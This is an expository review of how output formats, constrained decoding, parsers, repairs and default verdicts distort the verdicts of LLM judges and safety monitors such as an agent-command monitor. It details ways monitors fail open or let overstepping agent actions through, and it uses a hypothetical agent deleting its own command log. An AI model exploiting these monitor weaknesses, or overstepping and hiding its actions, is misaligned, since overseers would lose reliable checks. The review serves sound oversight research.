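# How format constraints and output repair distort AI judgments used in oversight

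## How a model's judgment becomes a recorded verdict

A language model acts as a judge when it assesses what another AI system has written or done. Developers use judges to grade test answers, pick out harmful content, and look for misbehaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and operating software. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one model together with one prompt that sets out the criteria, which returns a verdict with an explanation. By this definition, changing the prompt creates a new judge even if the model stays the same.

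A monitor is a judge that runs while an agent is at work, and its verdict can block an action, flag it or call in a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such monitor, which checks the commands of the company's programming agent before they run. It replaces a human reviewer, who in practice approved 93% of requests. The monitor first gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is yes, it checks the action again, this time reasoning in writing. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the one-word check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But on a small set of 52 actions that overstepped what the user wanted, adding the second check raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the monitor now runs by default on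 the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

The program that holds back a command needs a value it can test, such as yes or no, or a number to compare with a limit, rather than a paragraph of prose. So developers ask the judge for its conclusion in a fixed form and write code to collect it. The label or score that this code stores is the verdict, and the judge's text exactly as generated is the raw reply. The verdict can differ from the conclusion in the raw reply.

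### Tokens, JSON and schemas

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. It does not revise earlier tokens, so a judge that writes "true" before its explanation generates that explanation from text that already contains "true".

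JSON is a plain-text notation for labelled values that almost any programming language can read. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that a reply may contain. For example, a monitor's schema might require a true-or-false field called `suspicious` and a text field called `reason`.

Suppose a user tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent runs a command that empties a folder containing the log of its own commands. The monitor has to decide whether the agent may continue or a person should review the case. With no required format, it would write: "There is not enough evidence to tell whether the agent deleted the log on purpose. The timing looks suspicious, but the command would have removed everything in that folder."

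That is a valid conclusion, but the monitor's schema has no label for it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a claim about an agent "undecidable" when a record needed to settle it is missing, and says the auditor should name that record. Zhao adds that even complete records do not establish what a person intended. Fact-checking has a similar label, "not enough info", but models apply it unevenly. In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to check claims against large databases. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to use the label on about a third of the claims the database could not settle, while a Qwen3 model used it on about half of the claims the database could settle.

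### From the prompt to the action

The pipeline begins with the format instruction, the part of the prompt that asks for JSON with these two fields. The probability of everything the model writes depends on this instruction, so it may change the judge's conclusion as well as how the judge writes it. Such prompts often also include an instruction for what the judge should do when unsure. In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis and colleagues used judges to remove faulty test items and told them "If you are unsure, answer no", because they preferred losing a good item to keeping a bad one. Anthropic tells the one-word stage of its monitor to "err on the side of blocking". Given the same log, the *CLAIMDB* wording would push the monitor towards false and Anthropic's would push it towards true.

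Models do not always follow format instructions, so many pipelines also enforce the format through constrained decoding. Before choosing each token, the software removes any that could not lead to a permitted reply. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a program that checks the partial reply against a formal grammar and returns the list of allowed tokens. The software then redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among the allowed ones.

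In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) distinguish format constraints, which fix how the model writes its answer, down to the braces and quotation marks, from validity constraints, which fix which answers it can give. The monitor's schema imposes both. After writing the field name `suspicious`, the model might put 90% of its probability on some way of saying "unclear", 6% on false and 4% on true (invented figures). Enforcement masks the "unclear" answers, which raises false to 60%, so software that always takes the most probable token records false every time. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer is among those permitted. The last condition fails in this example because the right answer is "unclear", which the schema does not permit.

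OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may invent values when the input does not suit the schema. The same guide explains how to let a field hold "null", meaning no value, which the monitor could then have returned. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that turning on enforcement automatically adds a prompt explaining the expected format, so comparing results with the feature on and off measures the combined effect of the prompt and the enforcement.

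The model then produces a raw reply, which may be incomplete even when the format is enforced. Anthropic lists two exceptions to enforcement. A refusal on safety grounds takes precedence over the schema, and a reply that reaches the length limit is cut off there. Length limits can also change the model's conclusions. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines whether models decline to call a software tool when none is needed. Stopping the answer at its first line lowered accuracy on those cases by 20.0 points, and also enforcing a fixed list of options raised it by 19.5. The net loss was half a point, so someone who saw only that figure would miss both effects.

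Next, a parser looks for the verdict in the raw reply. With enforced JSON this is nearly trivial, although Anthropic cautions that a value may come back with different capitalization from the schema, which is enough to defeat an exact comparison. With free text the developer has to decide how hard the parser should look:

- The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, accepts recognized labels and treats missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions as invalid. It does not infer a verdict from free text.
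- *SLMJury* (2026) tries six kinds of pattern in turn. The last resort is a search of the whole reply for "correct" or "incorrect", where the final occurrence decides.
- *Context Over Content* (2026) searches for the words "safe" and "unsafe", then for common phrasings, then for a numeric score, and hands anything left over to a second model. This produced a verdict for all 18,240 judgments, which is a measure of coverage and not of whether the verdicts match what the judges concluded.

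A keyword search on the monitor's free reply would find "suspicious" in the remark about timing and record true.

A parse failure occurs when the software cannot read a verdict. These failures are unevenly distributed. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), where judges assessed code comments, one large Qwen3 model had almost no failures in most settings but many when the prompt asked it to reason step by step in Greek. Some judges in the study also returned valid but empty JSON, which the software can parse even though it contains no verdict.

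Many pipelines try a repair at this point, an automatic change that makes the reply parse or fit the schema. Some repairs, such as restoring a missing bracket, don't affect the conclusion. Biskupski and Kleber found that Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces into field names and verdicts, so they loosened their parser to keep the model in the study. But suppose the monitor, running without enforcement, had put "unclear" in the `suspicious` field. The schema requires a truth value, and Python's built-in conversion turns any non-empty text into true, even the text "false". A repair script that uses this conversion would record true, while one that replaces invalid values with false would record false.

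The pipeline can also retry by asking the judge again, with or without the error message. An error message that `suspicious` must be true or false is in effect a new instruction not to abstain, and the monitor might now answer false because it cannot point to proof. Even with an unchanged prompt, a retry produces a new judgment. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same chatbot answers, at settings that should make output repeatable. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped between runs, and in the pilot studies the rate on close calls was 30% to 38%. These were not monitoring decisions, but the log deletion is about as close a call as a monitor will see, and I would not expect the verdict on it to be more stable.

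When the retries run out, the software records a default verdict. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) carries the model's previous estimate forward. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the label "unknown", which counts as a safety failure, though none of the 72,620 judged outputs needed it. A monitor that defaults to false fails open, letting the agent carry on although the check has failed, while one that defaults to true fails closed and stops the agent. In both cases, the verdict recorded for the log deletion did not come from a model.

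Some monitors return a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. *Telling FIBS* (2026) prompts its monitor for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 between two fixed tags. A scale leaves room for doubt, but a 50 could mean strong evidence on both sides or no evidence on either, and whether it is flagged depends on whether the cut-off is, say, 40 or 60. Parsing errors also affect this step. The parser for judging tasks in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* takes the first whole number from 1 to 100 that it finds. If a monitor's reply opened with "The agent deleted 3 files", the same rule would record a suspicion score of 3.

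The last step is the action, and the developer decides what each verdict triggers. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), an agent lists ways its next action could be wrong and marks each suspicion true, false or, if it cannot settle the matter beforehand, deferred. The action goes ahead unless some suspicion is marked true, so a deferred suspicion permits the action just as a false one does. In Claude Code, a blocked agent has to look for a safer route, and Anthropic brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The agent in the log example might never be blocked that often.

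### Worse, changed or lost

A wrong verdict in the record can have quite different causes, and it helps to ask three questions separately.

The format instruction and its enforcement act while the model is producing its answer, so any damage to the judgment is already in the raw reply. Reading that reply will not reveal the damage. To detect it, someone has to run the same cases without the format and compare the results, preferably on cases with known answers.

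The keyword search and the conversion of "unclear" to true both changed the judgment after the model made it. Anyone can find such changes by comparing raw replies with recorded verdicts, provided the pipeline kept the raw replies, including those that a retry replaced.

A default verdict fills a field when the software has read no judgment, and in the record it looks like any other verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, avoids this by keeping verdicts, refusals and malformed output separate and never converting a malformed reply to the nearest label. If it counted refusals as another label, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score for consistency.

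The enforced "false" in the log example does not fit neatly under any of the three. The model had not yet written a conclusion to change, but its probabilities strongly favoured one that the schema did not allow.

Researchers disagree about where the main danger lies. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) blames enforcement, because a rigid schema can interfere with the reasoning a small model needs to do, and the result is "wrong answer, valid schema". In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) blame the format instruction. They report that it lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, against 1.6 for enforcement, in tests of mathematics, science and logic on six models with downloadable weights. Ayyagari argues that reliable measurement requires strict schemas, having found no readable verdict in about 24% of one judge's free-text replies.

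## The case that enforced formats distort judgment

The first argument against enforcing a format is that it can change which valid reply a language model is most likely to give. A model assigns a probability to every possible reply. A faithful method would discard the replies that don't fit the schema and scale up the rest by a common factor, so that a reply twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Constrained decoding instead removes forbidden tokens and rescales the remaining ones at every step, before the rest of the reply has been generated. This can change how likely the valid replies are relative to one another.

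### Masking one token at a time

Let p(t | h) be the probability that the model gives to token t after the text h, and let A(h) be the set of tokens that could still lead to a valid reply. Masking the forbidden tokens replaces p with

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if t is in A(h), and 0 otherwise,

where α(h) is the total probability of the tokens in A(h). The faithful method works on whole replies instead. It takes the model's probability for a complete valid reply and divides it by the total probability of all valid replies.

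*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example. A model writes strings of three binary digits, all equally likely, and the constraint allows only strings with exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, so each should have probability 1/3. With masking, the first digit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, because the mask checks only whether a digit can begin a valid string, not how many valid strings begin with it. After a 1, the only valid continuation is 00, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, 001 and 010 are equally likely, so each has probability 1/4.

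Masking does not account for the chance that the model, writing freely from a given point, would end up with a valid reply. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this chance "expected future grammaticality" in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. A faithful method multiplies each token's probability by this chance before rescaling. Masking in effect uses 1 for every token whose chance is above zero. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove bounds on the resulting distortion at a single step. The bounds depend on how widely the chances differ among the permitted tokens. If the chances are all equal, masking is exact at that step.

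### How a verdict can flip

Suppose a monitor must answer with one of two labels, `no_issue` or `violation`, and the model's vocabulary splits `no_issue` into "no" and "_issue". In this example, which uses invented figures, the unconstrained model starts with "no" with probability 0.45. After "no", it continues with "_issue" 40% of the time and otherwise writes "no clear answer". It starts with "violation" with probability 0.35 and stops there 95% of the time. The remaining 0.20 goes to other openings.

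Without the format constraint, the model writes `no_issue` with probability 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 and `violation` with probability 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33. Masking removes the 0.20 probability on disallowed first tokens and divides the rest by 0.80, which raises the probability of "no" from 0.45 to 0.56. The only permitted continuation after "no" is "_issue", so the model now writes `no_issue` with probability 0.56.

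| Reply | Free generation | Model's own preference between the labels | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `no_issue` | 18% | 35% | 56% |
| `violation` | 33% | 65% | 44% |
| Anything else | 49% | – | – |

Without masking, the model would answer `violation` almost twice as often as `no_issue`, but the pipeline records `no_issue` more often than not. Software that always takes the most probable token would record `no_issue` every time. "No" is a common way to begin an English sentence, and masking turns every reply that begins with it into `no_issue`, even though 60% of those replies would have read "no clear answer". A monitor with this error lets actions through when the model would have given no clear answer.

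The effect depends on how the vocabulary splits the labels into tokens. If each label is a single token, masking divides both probabilities by the same number, so the odds between them don't change. This is a good reason to choose one-token labels, but it doesn't protect completely, because a label that is also a common opening word, such as "no", can still gain probability from longer replies that begin with it.

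This example meets the conditions of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem that masking cannot lower expected accuracy, and its results are consistent with the theorem. If the right verdict is `violation`, free generation gives it 33% of the time and masking 44%, so masking raises accuracy. But the theorem's baseline counts every unusable reply as wrong. A pipeline that discarded unusable replies and asked again would get `violation` 65% of the time. The appropriate baseline depends on what the developer would do with an unusable reply, and in oversight the developer can often ask again or call in a person.

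*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal with real probabilities. A model had to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer offers, 19.21% to its valid replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else. When a mask blocked invalid names, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%, while `linalg.matrix_rank` got only 20.12%. The mask allowed the token "matrix" because some valid names begin with it. After "matrix_", the model gave "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask removed that option and the model could not go back to change the earlier tokens.

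Park and colleagues found the same problem when they prompted the model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because once the model chose 0 as the first digit, it could only produce 00000.

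### Feasible mass

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantity α(h) in the masking formula the feasible mass. The paper uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to quantify how far masking moves the next-token distribution, and shows that this divergence equals log(1/α) at each step. If the model already puts all its probability on permitted tokens, α is 1 and the distortion is zero. If α is 0.01, masking makes each permitted token a hundred times as likely. Over whole replies, the total divergence is the sum of log(1/α) across all steps, averaged over the replies that masking produces.

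They also show that masking divides a valid reply's original probability by the product of the feasible masses along its path. In the monitor example, the path to `no_issue` has feasible masses of 0.80 and 0.40, and the path to `violation` has 0.80 and 0.95. Dividing 0.18 by 0.32 gives the 56%, and dividing 0.33 by 0.76 gives the 44%. Masking therefore gives a larger boost to the label with the less natural continuation.

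This formula also limits what an auditor can learn from feasible mass. In the monitor example, the total divergence is 0.76 in natural logarithms, but even the faithful method would have a divergence of 0.67, because half of the model's free replies are not valid labels. Most of the measured distortion thus comes from requiring a label at all.

The opening brace of a JSON object is an even clearer case. Reddy and colleagues show a model that is more likely to begin with "Ok" or "Th" than with a brace, so the feasible mass at the first token (the total probability of the tokens the format allows) is close to zero. But every valid reply starts with the same brace, so dividing by the feasible mass scales all their probabilities equally and leaves their relative odds unchanged.

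Reddy and colleagues also argue that such forced tokens put the model in a context it would rarely have produced, where its later predictions may be worse. That is an empirical claim, and their example doesn't settle it. The model answered 27 when asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a schema with only an answer field, but gave the correct answer, 14, when it could write a free draft first. Since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, the error seems at least as likely to come from having no room for working as from an unfamiliar context. The same ambiguity affects one of their largest gains, in which a model with 1 billion parameters improved from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when it drafted before filling in the schema.

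### Corrections and what they cost

If masking is the problem, one can try to sample from the faithful distribution instead, a task Park and colleagues call grammar-aligned decoding. This is difficult because the chance that a partial reply will end up valid depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to add up. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and redraws until a reply is valid. It becomes impractically slow when valid replies are rare.

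Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, begins as ordinary masking. After each reply, it records how much probability the mask removed at each point and lowers its estimates of the chance of reaching a valid ending from those points. The estimates converge on the true values as samples accumulate. But the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, so ASAp does not help a monitor that samples only one verdict per action.

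Their results also show that matching a model's own distribution more closely does not necessarily produce more correct answers. They ran Mistral-7B on 36 problems, with 2,000 samples for each. On the two kinds of programming task, ASAp came closer than masking to the model's own distribution but solved roughly the same set of problems. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp was right 1,588 times and masking 12 times, but on another, ASAp was right 69 times and masking 363 times. ASAp converged slowly on some problems, and sampling more faithfully does not correct a model's poor judgment.

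Later methods make different trades between accuracy and speed:

- Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, keep rejection sampling exact but rule out every invalid beginning they encounter, so that the model never repeats it. On generating test files for a database engine, the method still rejected 70% to 95% of attempts after 100 samples. A simpler adaptive version sometimes rejected more than 99% after 1,000.
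- Li and colleagues let the software backtrack. In the PyTorch example, once it finds that "rank" is forbidden, it keeps the token "matrix" with a probability of only about 0.9% and otherwise tries a different beginning.
- Dang and colleagues train a simpler statistical model to estimate the chance of finishing validly. Generation took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for masking, and there was a one-time training cost of a few GPU hours.
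- Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learn a small correction from 1,000 free replies per grammar. It reduced the divergence from the faithful distribution by a factor of four to five on average, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. ASAp took up to 20 times as long.
- Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some remaining distortion in return for less computation.

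*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on, rewarding it for the complete reply. The retrained model is a new judge, so someone would have to validate it again before using it for oversight, and the speed figures don't include that work.

Better sampling improves accuracy, but unevenly. Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write database queries. With a single sample, ordinary masking got 59.8% right and their learned method got 56.2%. When the software developed eight partial replies in parallel and repeatedly copied the promising ones, the learned method got 69.1% right, compared with 67.2% when ordinary masking proposed the tokens. So most of the improvement came from running several candidates, which a developer can do with a standard mask.

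Sampling faithfully is much easier for verdicts than for program code or database queries, because a field that holds one of two labels has only two valid values. If the provider exposes token probabilities, software can compute the model's probability for each complete label and compare them, which gives the faithful distribution exactly with little computation. Otherwise, a developer can resample until the reply is valid, which would take two attempts on average in the monitor example. The sampling flaw is therefore a weak argument against fixed labels, but a better one against using a generic mask to select between them, particularly when the label names differ in length or begin with common words.

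### Experiments on reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the experimental debate. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small open models on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K, joining the last letters of a list of words, and tracking objects as people swap them. It compared free text with three ways of getting a format: asking for it in the prompt, turning on JSON mode (which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields), and having the model answer freely and then convert its answer. The researchers averaged results over nine prompts to allow for sensitivity to wording, and used a language model to extract the final answers so that parsing errors would not count as reasoning errors.

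JSON mode did worst in most of the reasoning comparisons, while letting the model answer freely and converting the answer afterwards barely reduced performance. The most striking failure, on the last-letter task, happened because every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. A mask that enforced the order of the fields would have prevented this.

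Tam and colleagues later tested such a mask, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o mini that could enforce a full schema. Accuracy in percent was:

| Task | Free text | Format requested in prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The enforced schema beat both the format request and JSON mode on all three tasks. It scored 2.9 points below free text on GSM8K and 3.0 points above it on last letters, but on two of the tasks the gap to free text was smaller than the variation between prompts. If stricter constraints always did more harm, the enforced schema should have scored worst. The results fit the view of Lee and colleagues that the format instruction causes most of the harm.

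Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and the others were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, all six instruction-tuned models did worse with enforced JSON output, losing from 2.4 points (Llama 3) to 11.3 points (DeepSeek's chat model). These results are more relevant to oversight than the base-model results because developers normally build judges on instruction-tuned models.

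Schall and de Melo conclude that constraints often help base models. Llama 3's score rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral's from 64.7% to 71.5%. But scores fell for the other three base models, including OLMo, which dropped from 72.0% to 38.0%, so on this test the effect seems to depend more on the particular model than on whether it is a base model. The scoring may also exaggerate the losses, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the right phrase, and an unconstrained reply of up to 64 tokens has more room to include it than a short JSON value.

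Their explanation is that the mask forces models away from wording they would give a high probability. When the free answer was right and the constrained one wrong, they found that the first answer token had a lower probability under the constraint. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the first token of a free reply may be a word like "The", which can have a high probability even when the answer is still uncertain. They also chose only cases where the constrained answer was wrong, and wrong answers tend to have lower probability anyway.

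### When the answer is a label

The evidence for harm is much less consistent on tasks where the model picks a label, as a judge usually does. Tam and colleagues included four classification tasks, among them choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases based on a patient's profile. JSON mode matched and sometimes beat the other methods, and it considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's diagnoses. They suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces mistakes in selection. That may be right, but JSON mode alone guarantees only valid JSON, so the model could still name a disease that isn't on the list.

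Schall and de Melo also describe classification as relatively stable, but some of the scores they report changed by more than 10 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, the JSON format lowered the instruction-tuned Llama 3's score from 54.4% to 41.0% and Phi-3's from 67.4% to 55.4%. The other four instruction-tuned models lost between about 1 and 4 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the changes ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 15.8.

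Step-by-step masking cannot have caused any of these changes, because the models did not generate answers in this test. Schall and de Melo placed the opening of a JSON object before each candidate answer and compared the candidates' probabilities. This is the exact scoring method described above for verdicts, and it removes the sampling flaw. Accuracy still moved by more than ten points for some models, which suggests that the JSON context itself can change which answer a model favours. Exact scoring correctly measures a model's preference in that context, but the preference might differ in plain text.

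It is uncertain how far this applies to current monitors. In clear cases, a recent large model that has seen the permitted labels in its prompt will probably put nearly all its probability on them, so masking other tokens distorts little. The risk is concentrated in doubtful cases, where the model would otherwise have hedged or explained. An average over a benchmark of mostly clear cases could hide this risk.

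### Valid replies with wrong contents

The strongest evidence against enforcement concerns very small models, which matter because they take so little compute that they can check every action. In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 generated problems each, in five output modes, for 15,000 replies in total. The problems covered arithmetic, strings, object tracking, logic and calendar requests. Ray mainly compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had only an answer field.

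| Measure | JSON requested in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answers, readable or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers that fit the schema | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema hardly changed the number of usable right answers, because many of the right answers in prompt-only mode came in broken JSON. Nearly 40% of the prompt-only replies were visibly unusable, so a pipeline could have retried them or sent them to a person. With the schema enforced, almost nine in ten replies were wrong but looked fine. Among the replies that software could read, the share of right answers fell from about 20% to 11%. Losing the visible failures is serious for a monitor, because a parse failure at least shows that the check did not work.

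The effect varied widely between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. Arithmetic accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, as one would expect from a schema that leaves no space for working. On logic problems with a true-or-false answer, the closest thing in the set to a verdict, accuracy fell only from 36.8% to 33.3%, and usable right answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3%. Accuracy in both modes was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models showed almost no ability to judge these problems. One of the three, SmolLM2, gained accuracy under the schema because it wrote JSON so poorly without enforcement. The loss persisted in a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

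In a separate experiment, Ray had Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with enforcement. Parse failures can't explain the drop, because every reply fitted the schema in both modes. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

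Masking that removes only invalid tokens cannot easily explain this. If a model already writes a valid entry every time, such a mask should leave nearly every reply unchanged, so something else must have differed between the two modes. The enforcement program may have permitted less than the schema does, for example only one order of fields or one style of spacing. Ray treats the constraint as a property of the whole serving system, and reports that SmolLM2's accuracy under the same schema differed between two such programs, vLLM and SGLang. Moving a monitor from one to the other could therefore change its verdicts even if the model, prompt and schema stayed the same.

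## The case that the format instruction, not the enforcement, does the harm

When developers turn on enforcement, they usually change the prompt too, so a fall in accuracy could come from the new prompt rather than the enforcement. Critics raised this objection to Tam and colleagues' experiments within four months, and later researchers have tried to measure the two effects separately.

### Unequal prompts in the 2024 experiments

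The first reply came from .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt (2024) examined the recorded data. One of the worst results was for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which scored below 10% in JSON mode at joining the last letters of words. The prompt for that test told the model "You must use the tool", but it named no tool, did not mention JSON and listed no fields. The plain-text prompt did specify the answer format.

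Kurt also found that measured accuracy depended heavily on the parser. On a single set of recorded plain-text replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern search, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a looser set of patterns that Kurt wrote by hand.

Kurt then reran all three reasoning tasks on the same model with better prompts. Enforcement raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on shuffled objects. These gains are small (four points on last letters is six questions out of 150), and the last-letter schema helped the model by allowing only answers of four capital letters. On GSM8K and last letters, Kurt's prompt asked for JSON whether or not the software enforced it, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcement but not how asking for JSON affects accuracy.

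Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and rewrote the prompts so that the unenforced runs answered in ordinary text. For Llama 3, Kurt's conclusion held up: the two modes were within about a point of each other on GSM8K and shuffled objects, and enforcement was four points ahead on last letters. Castillo then ran GPT-4o mini. It also did about equally well in both modes on GSM8K and last letters, but not on shuffled objects, where accuracy in percent was:

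| Output method | No examples in prompt | Three examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 95.1 | 92.7 |
| Function calling (the model fills in a tool's fields) | 79.7 | 69.5 |
| JSON mode | 81.7 | 62.6 |
| Enforced schema | 89.8 | 65.9 |

Castillo concludes that structured output can hurt, even though Tam and colleagues did not test it properly. In the table, the enforced schema lost 24 points when Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, while free text lost about two. The output method did not change, so most of that loss must come from the prompt. Developers often put examples of well-formed verdicts into a judge's prompt, and they would probably not suspect that the examples could make the judge worse.

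### Splitting the loss

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Each model first answered freely. The researchers then added a format request to the prompt, as a grammar, worked examples or both, and finally turned on enforcement with the same prompt. They tested six models with downloadable weights (3 to 32 billion parameters) and four available only as a service, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions with four options, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. On the first three, a right answer counted even if the reply broke the format.

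The average losses given earlier, 3.9 points from the format request and 1.6 from enforcement, come from the six downloadable models. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for statistical significance. The format had a significant effect in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect appeared even without enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of well-formed replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-text accuracy was 61.5%.

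The balance differs between tasks. For JSON alone, averaging the published results over the six models gives these losses in percentage points:

| Task | Loss from asking for JSON | Further loss from enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Science questions, four options | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Enforcement can also do substantial harm. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points in mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON and 22.8 when the software also enforced it. On the science questions, nearly all the loss came from the instruction. Those questions are closer to a judge's work, since the model picks from a short list. If that result carries over, turning off enforcement would recover very little for a judge built on a small open model. This conclusion is tentative, because there were only 198 science questions and few of the individual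 effects on them were significant.

The split also depends on the order in which the researchers added the two steps. They enforced the format only when the prompt also asked for it, because enforcing an unmentioned format produced incoherent output. The 1.6 points are therefore what enforcement adds to a prompt that already asks for the format.

Asking for JSON seems to make a model worse at science partly because it changes how much the model writes. The formatted reply was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of pairs. Right answers turned wrong least often when the length stayed about the same, and more than 40% of the time when it changed most. Overall, about a quarter of right answers turned wrong, whether or not the format was enforced. But the test took one random sample per question from each model, so some of those answers would also have changed between two free-text runs.

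Scoring can also inflate the measured loss. The average loss in mathematics was 10.1 points when a rule-based parser scored the answers. It fell by about a third, to 6.6 points, when Lee and colleagues had a language model compare the answers instead, because the parser had missed correct answers written in unfamiliar markup.

### Newer models and heavier schemas

Three of the four closed models scored higher on average with the format request. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Enforcing JSON did not consistently harm the three newer models either.

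GPT-5.4 nano did break down when the software enforced any format other than JSON. In mathematics its accuracy fell from 88.9% in free text to 29.5% with an enforced XML grammar. Asking for XML without enforcing it had lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points, so here the enforcement did the harm. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 nano on enforced JSON only. A developer who uses a grammar to enforce custom tags around a monitor's verdict may therefore be using the model in a way its training did not cover.

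The good results for closed models also come from light schemas, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a much heavier schema that required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, verified steps and a final answer. With only the instruction and no grammar enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on hard competition problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%.

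Most of that drop came from the 2,048-token limit, which 49% of Haiku's replies reached. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. A monitor with many required fields and a tight length limit could fail in the same way.

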